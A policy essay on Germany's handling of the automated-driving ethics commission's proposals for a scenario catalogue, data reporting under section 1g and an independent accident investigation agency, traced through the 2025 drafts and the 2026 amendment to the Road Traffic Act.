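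Finally, manufacturers could tune their systems to the tests. This is partly what the catalogue is for, since a car that has learned to handle a wet motorway is safer on wet motorways. But the car might pass a known scenario and fail a slightly different one. Volkswagen was an extreme case of tuning to a test in the emissions scandal of 2015, when its software recognised the official test and reduced emissions only during it. Testers can vary the distance, speed and light in each scenario and keep some scenarios secret. The secret ones would have to change regularly, because a manufacturer whose car fails will want to know why, and the explanation would reveal the scenario.

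These objections can be answered, but that requires much more than the commission offered. A useful catalogue would need a legal duty to report, access to protected recordings and an organisation able to run its own tests.

### What Germany did with the proposal

The government's version was narrower. In its action plan, it wanted the still unnamed neutral body to draw up general requirements from the catalogue, but the plan mentioned neither reports from manufacturers nor acceptance tests. Officials would also develop the catalogue first and hand it over later, so it could be a finished list of scenarios, whereas the commission wanted one that keeps growing as vehicles make new mistakes.

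The government commissioned research from BASt, but this did not make the institute the catalogue's permanent keeper. Bundesregierung's *Die Zukunft fährt autonom* (2024), the national strategy for autonomous driving, lists the commission's rules and a 2024 guide for assessing the areas in which autonomous vehicles may operate among Germany's milestones, but it does not list a scenario catalogue. Such lists are selective, but a neutral body that was collecting errors from the whole car industry would have been an obvious entry.

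Researchers were still pursuing the idea in 2022, when Tobias Hesse, a coordinator of the acatech study, and colleagues published a paper on industry-wide fleet learning and a shared data platform to reduce the risks of automated driving. Science Media Center's *Wie weit ist die Forschung mit dem autonomen Fahren?* lists the paper among the experts' references.

The best-known German work on scenarios is PEGASUS, a research project that the economics ministry funded from 2016 to 2019. According to Lemmer, it was meant to establish generally accepted quality criteria, tools and scenarios for releasing highly automated driving functions. PEGASUS concentrated on motorways, and two successor projects, VVM and SET Level, dealt with city traffic and simulation. Its researchers described a scenario first in words ("a car cuts in"), then as ranges of values, and finally as a single test with fixed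 values, such as a gap of 12 metres, which made it easy to vary a test. PEGASUS mainly dealt with what an automated car must be able to handle, whereas the commission wanted to collect what such cars had got wrong. The project also did not require manufacturers to report errors.

Some approval regulations also contain scenarios. UN Regulation 157, for Level 3 lane keeping, includes guidance on vehicles that cut in. Under this guidance, the system should avoid any collision that a competent and careful driver would avoid, and the model of that driver brakes after a delay of 0.75 seconds. EU Regulation 2022/1426 lists traffic scenarios for the approval of fully automated vehicles. These lists resemble the acceptance tests in Rule 18, but they change only when lawmakers amend them.

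### The data under section 1g

The nearest German equivalent to the commission's reporting system is section 1g of the Road Traffic Act, which parliament added in 2021 for autonomous (Level 4) vehicles. The vehicle's keeper must store 13 kinds of data, including position, speed, acceleration, weather, software version and the times when the autonomous function was switched on or off. The keeper must do this when the human supervisor intervenes, in accidents and near misses, when the vehicle changes lane or swerves unexpectedly, and when operation is disrupted. The keeper must send the data to the KBA on request if the authority needs them to monitor safe operation.

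This goes further than section 11.2 in one respect, because storage is compulsory and the law explicitly mentions near misses. But the list does not include camera images or a record of the objects the software detected. After a near miss with a cyclist, the KBA could see when and how hard the vehicle braked, but it could not tell from the listed data alone whether the software had misclassified the cyclist as a parked bicycle, which is the kind of error the catalogue was supposed to collect.

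The data are also likely to be sparse. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages found in May 2026 that neither Level 3 nor Level 4 systems had reached German roads in significant numbers. A separate storage rule for Level 3 cars covers far less data. When the Greens asked in 2020 whether accident analysts would get access to those data, the government replied that this might need new legislation, which it was examining.

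Section 1g allows the KBA to share non-personal data for research, including research on accidents and automation, but does not require it to. The data may go to universities, other research institutes, and federal, state and local authorities that work on research, development, transport planning or urban planning. Manufacturers are not on the list. If a university studied one company's near misses, a competitor whose cars have the same weakness would have no right to see the data.

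## Why did the commission want an independent agency, and has Germany created one?

The commission thought nobody could write satisfactory rules in advance for crashes in which a vehicle can save some people only by sacrificing others. In Rule 8 it therefore proposed an independent public agency to learn from the cases that occur. As of December 2026, Germany does not appear to have created one. In July 2025 the transport ministry circulated a draft law that would have let BASt investigate crashes involving automated vehicles. The bill that the government sent to parliament in January 2026 did not list this power among its aims, and parliament passed the bill without adding it.

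### The argument in Rule 8

Rule 8 deals with what the English edition by BMVI calls "genuine dilemmatic decisions", such as a decision between one human life and another. The argument runs as follows:

1. Such a decision depends on the actual situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people affected.
2. Engineers therefore cannot standardise it, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.
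3. The law judges a human driver afterwards and takes special circumstances into account.
4. Nobody can readily turn these judgments into general rules fixed in advance, or into software.
5. For this reason, "perhaps more than any other", an independent public agency should systematically process the lessons learned.

The third step relies on a distinction in German criminal law between whether an act is unlawful and whether the person is to blame for it. A driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, because the law does not allow anyone to sacrifice a life, even to save more lives. But a court can acquit the driver without approving of the act if it finds that the driver, who may have been terrified and had only half a second to react, was not to blame. A programmer who makes the same choice months earlier, without that fear or time pressure, does not have this excuse.

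The commission suggested calling the agency either the "Federal Bureau for the Investigation of Accidents Involving Automated Transport Systems" or the "Federal Office for Safety in Automated and Connected Transport". The first would investigate accidents and make recommendations, while the second might also set rules or approve vehicles, and would then have to investigate its own decisions.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. If the judgment in one dilemma does not carry over to the next, an agency that studied a hundred of them still could not tell a programmer how to handle another. The word "readily" leaves some room, since courts also develop general principles from individual cases, but they need many cases to do so. Suppose automated cars were involved in 1,000 injury crashes a year and one in 10,000 such crashes forced a genuine choice between lives (both figures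 are invented). The agency would then see one such case every ten years.

The premises also don't justify making the agency public and independent. A university could study dilemmas just as well if it had the evidence. The missing premise is that, after any crash involving an automated vehicle, the manufacturer holds most of the evidence and has an interest in how others interpret it.

### Ordinary failures give a stronger reason

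The best-known death caused by a self-driving car did not involve a dilemma. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the data on her earlier movement that it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross where there is no crossing. The safety driver, who should have been watching the road, was looking at a phone.

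These findings were useful to every company that builds such software, and engineers could act on them without settling any question of moral philosophy. Such failures are also likely to be far more common than dilemmas, so an agency would learn faster by studying them.

Some apparent dilemmas would turn out to be ordinary failures too. A car travelling at 50 km/h might notice two pedestrians so late that it can only choose which one to hit. If its sensors could have detected them two seconds earlier, it would have had another 28 metres, twice the distance it needs to stop. Examining only the choice of victim would miss the cause. To find it, an investigator has to establish what the sensors recorded, how the software interpreted it and when the brakes responded, as in a case like Tempe.

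This fits the commission's priorities better than Rule 8's argument does. Rule 5 calls for technology that prevents critical situations from arising, and under section 11.2, misread traffic situations would be passed to the agency that Rule 8 proposes. The agency might have fitted better in Rule 3, which makes the state responsible for monitoring. Its placement in Rule 8 makes it look like an answer to a philosophical puzzle, and the government treated it as one in its action plan.

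Outside the commission, the transport ministry's scientific advisory board and an expert quoted by the Science Media Center also supported the idea in 2017.

### What independence requires

Germany already has independent investigators for aircraft, ships and trains, but none for road vehicles. The Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (BFU) in Braunschweig dates from 1998. It investigates accidents to prevent future ones and leaves guilt and liability to the courts. The BFU is under the transport ministry, but by law the ministry cannot tell it whether to open an investigation or what to conclude. EU law also requires such a body to be independent of the authorities that certify aircraft and of anyone else whose interests could conflict with its task.

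To be independent of manufacturers, an investigator has to be able to secure the vehicle and its data, because a company's own account can leave out important facts. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path, and then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. Cruise later admitted that it had sent a federal regulator a false report that left out the dragging. Manufacturers still have to take part in investigations, because nobody else understands their software well enough. In aviation, aircraft manufacturers send technical advisers who work under the investigator's direction.

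Separation from the approving authority matters when a vehicle has passed every test and still fails, because the investigator must then ask whether the tests were good enough. If the KBA investigated, it would be examining its own approval. Germany dealt with a similar overlap on the railways in 2017, when it set up a separate accident bureau. Until then, the investigators' central office was part of the Federal Railway Authority, which supervises the railways.

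Safety investigators' relationship with prosecutors is more delicate because both have to investigate fatal crashes. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but found no basis for charging Uber. Their job was to determine who had committed a crime, which did nothing to fix the software. A safety investigator needs engineers to admit that they knew about a weakness, and they are unlikely to do so if the transcript goes to a prosecutor. EU aviation law therefore protects witness statements and cockpit voice recordings. Authorities may release them for other purposes only after deciding that the benefit outweighs the harm to the current investigation and future ones.

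Victims could still obtain evidence under such protection. The Road Traffic Act (Gesetze im Internet, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, 1909, consolidated text) already lets third parties demand stored data from the keeper of an autonomous vehicle if they need the data for a legal claim arising from an accident, regardless of what a safety investigator finds.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors of automated vehicle incidents, whose purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of these vehicles, not to establish blame or liability. They can enter premises, seize evidence and require people to provide information. The British government has aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors have no record to judge yet. They are in one respect less independent than Rule 8 would suggest, because the transport secretary appoints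 them and also authorises the vehicles. Much of their independence will depend on how freely they can publish criticism of an authorisation.

### From the action plan to the draft of 2025

The German government's 2017 action plan reduced the proposed agency to an institution that would accompany work on dilemmas. Later legislation concerned research at the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt). A bill before the Bundestag in 2021 was partly intended to allow more detailed rules for reorganising the institute's accident data research.

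The ministry went further in a draft amendment to the Road Traffic Act that it sent to associations in August 2024. In *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2024), its comments on the draft, the German Road Safety Council (DVR) specifically praised the detailed legal basis for accident research. The rules would have given BASt access to data on accidents that injured people, and on accidents involving vehicles with automated, autonomous or remotely controlled functions.

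The draft also gave a legal basis to GIDAS, the German In-Depth Accident Study. Since 1999, its research teams have gone to accident scenes, measured the traces and reconstructed what happened. The road safety council called the results invaluable for accident research. It also wanted the law to give police and courts an explicit right to the data. Police and courts need vehicle data to establish the facts, but their right to it would have to be separate from the researchers' own, because engineers would tell BASt much less if what they said could reach a prosecutor.

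After the change of government in 2025, the ministry revived the plan and began a new consultation in late July. Sections 63g to 63i of the new draft covered the investigation and research of road accidents. The cyclists' association ADFC welcomed them in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* because they would give BASt the tasks and powers to collect in-depth data systematically. The association pointed to rising accident numbers among cyclists and to the many crashes without another party that never enter the statistics. These are arguments for better accident research in general, and they don't depend on automated driving.

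The car industry read the same section as a far-reaching duty. According to VDA's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2025), the draft required an investigation of every accident involving an automated or autonomous vehicle, even if no one was hurt, and allowed BASt and outside helpers acting for it to enter business premises and remove data storage devices. The digital industry association Bitkom's comments, *5. Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2025), describe the same powers and add that manufacturers, operators and keepers would have had to help BASt inspect approval and registration documents.

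### The industry's objections

Both associations supported better accident research in principle but objected to the scope. They argued that a scratch in the paint or a bump while parking would have triggered an investigation, tying up officials without making anyone safer. VDA wanted to limit the duty to accidents with injuries or serious property damage. Bitkom would also have included accidents recorded by the police, as long as the damage was not trivial.

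BASt could not have examined every minor collision in depth, at least once automated cars became common. German police record about 2.5 million road accidents a year, most of them without injuries. But the amount of damage is a poor guide to how much investigators can learn from a crash. A car that touches a low bollard at walking pace may have failed to detect it, and could also fail to detect a small child. EU aviation law addresses this by requiring investigations of accidents and also of certain serious incidents, in which an accident nearly happened. The law for cars could require operators to briefly report every collision in automated mode and let the investigator choose which ones to investigate.

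The associations' second objection was to the outside helpers. Manufacturers would have to retrain them every time software changed, and would first have to settle data protection and confidentiality with them. Bitkom also wanted helpers to submit to audits by the companies whose secrets they saw, and to accept liability for leaks. This worry is reasonable if a helper also works for a competitor. But the BFU also uses commissioned outside investigators, and a small institute can hardly employ a specialist for every sensor and operating system. Clear rules on conflicts of interest would address the risk better than a ban on delegation.

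The associations' argument about duplication was stronger for documents than for crash data. The KBA already holds the approval papers, and state authorities hold those on operating areas, so BASt could get them without involving the manufacturer. For crash data, VDA wrote that vehicles automatically record such incidents and transmit them to the KBA. But Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act requires keepers to send the data only on request, and the data do not show what the software detected. The section also does not apply to Level 3 cars, which the draft's term "automated" appears to include. BASt could get some of these data from the KBA, but if it depended on the KBA, it would see only what the approving authority had requested.

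Bitkom also warned that the powers could disrupt the manufacturer's work. After a crash, a company has to find the cause, read out the data, decide whether its other vehicles may keep driving and report to the authorities. If BASt removed the storage device, the company could not do this work. A verified copy would solve most of the problem if the investigator supervised the copying.

Bitkom's legal objection is stronger. Bitkom argued that entering premises and seizing data carriers requires at least a judge's order. The German constitution does require such an order for searches, except in urgent cases, but the courts allow authorities to enter business premises for inspections under less strict conditions. A law could therefore let investigators inspect a depot during working hours but require a judge's order before they search an office against the company's will.

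More broadly, the VDA warned that heavy administrative demands could drive investment abroad. It gave no figures, and Britain is trying to attract the same companies with a law that gives inspectors similar powers.

### What parliament passed

The government's bill, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), reached the Bundestag in January 2026 as paper 21/3505. Its stated aims include digital driving licences, digital parking checks and a ban on the trade in penalty points, but not a duty to investigate accidents involving automated vehicles. In the 2025 draft, section 63f covered parking checks and the accident rules began at section 63g. The bill moves parking checks to section 63g and uses section 63f for BASt's accident investigations, which the bill's summary describes as in-depth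 scientific work.

For these investigations, the bill gives BASt automated access to the central vehicle register. The register records the type of vehicle and its registered keeper, but not what the vehicle's software did before the crash.

The bill's cost estimate is perhaps the clearest sign of how modest the plan had become. It puts the running material costs of accident research at BASt at 5,000 euros a year, which would not pay for a single serious crash investigation. It provides for new staff only at the KBA. It also expects no compliance costs for businesses, although an investigation duty like the one VDA described would certainly have caused some.

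The bill's summary does not explain why the duty disappeared. A transport ministry planning list, BMV (2025), has an entry with the same cost figures as this bill. The entry describes the project as urgent because of the digital driving licence, and notes that the interior ministry had at first blocked further consultation and still considered it contrary to EU law. It does not connect either point with accident investigation. VDA and Bitkom objected before the bill appeared, but that does not show that their objections caused the change.

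Accident investigation played no visible part in the parliamentary debate either. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2026), the transport committee heard experts on 23 February. The report's summary of their statements covers licences, parking and penalty points. On autonomous driving, it records only a proposal by the KBA's president for uniform national approval of operating areas. Dirk Heckmann, who had chaired the ethics commission's working group on data, could not attend but sent a written statement. The committee also proposed a resolution with further tasks for the government, on drunk cycling and the safety of emergency crews.

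The Bundestag passed the bill on 26 March 2026 with the committee's changes. The list of them in Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) contains no duty to investigate accidents. The bill evidently became law, since the consolidated Road Traffic Act in Gesetze im Internet cites an amending act of 12 May 2026 and contains the bill's new wording on automated driving. (German law now calls Level 3 functions simply "automated", which removes one source of confusion in the translations.)

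A later government bill on accident data does not appear to fill the gap. The *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsunfallstatistikgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, June 2026) responds to the partial legalisation of cannabis and the need for better data on its effects on road safety.

### Would BASt be independent enough?

BASt would be a better choice than the KBA because it has the technical knowledge for the job and does not approve vehicles. But both come under the transport ministry, which also helps write the rules under which the KBA approves vehicles. An honest crash investigation might find that those rules were inadequate. BASt advises the ministry on such questions, and after 2017 the government commissioned it to work on the scenario catalogue and dilemma scenarios, so it could end up investigating the failure of a test it had helped design.

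It is also closer to manufacturers than the BFU is. BASt set up GIDAS together with FAT, the car industry's research association, which is part of VDA. This is not improper, since the project looks for patterns across thousands of accidents and carmakers use the results to build safer cars. But if it published a report attributing a death to one manufacturer's software, the public would have reason to ask who paid for the investigation.

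The law would determine whether BASt could stay independent of prosecutors. In their comments on the 2025 draft, VDA and Bitkom mention protection for trade secrets but not for what engineers tell an investigator.

Under that draft, BASt would have had strong powers but would not clearly have met the commission's condition of independence. Parliament could make it more independent without founding a new authority by creating a separate unit at BASt with its own budget, barring the ministry from instructing the unit on individual cases, and requiring the unit to publish its reports. Parliament could also borrow a rule from EU aviation law, under which anyone who receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to say what they have done about it or why they have done nothing.
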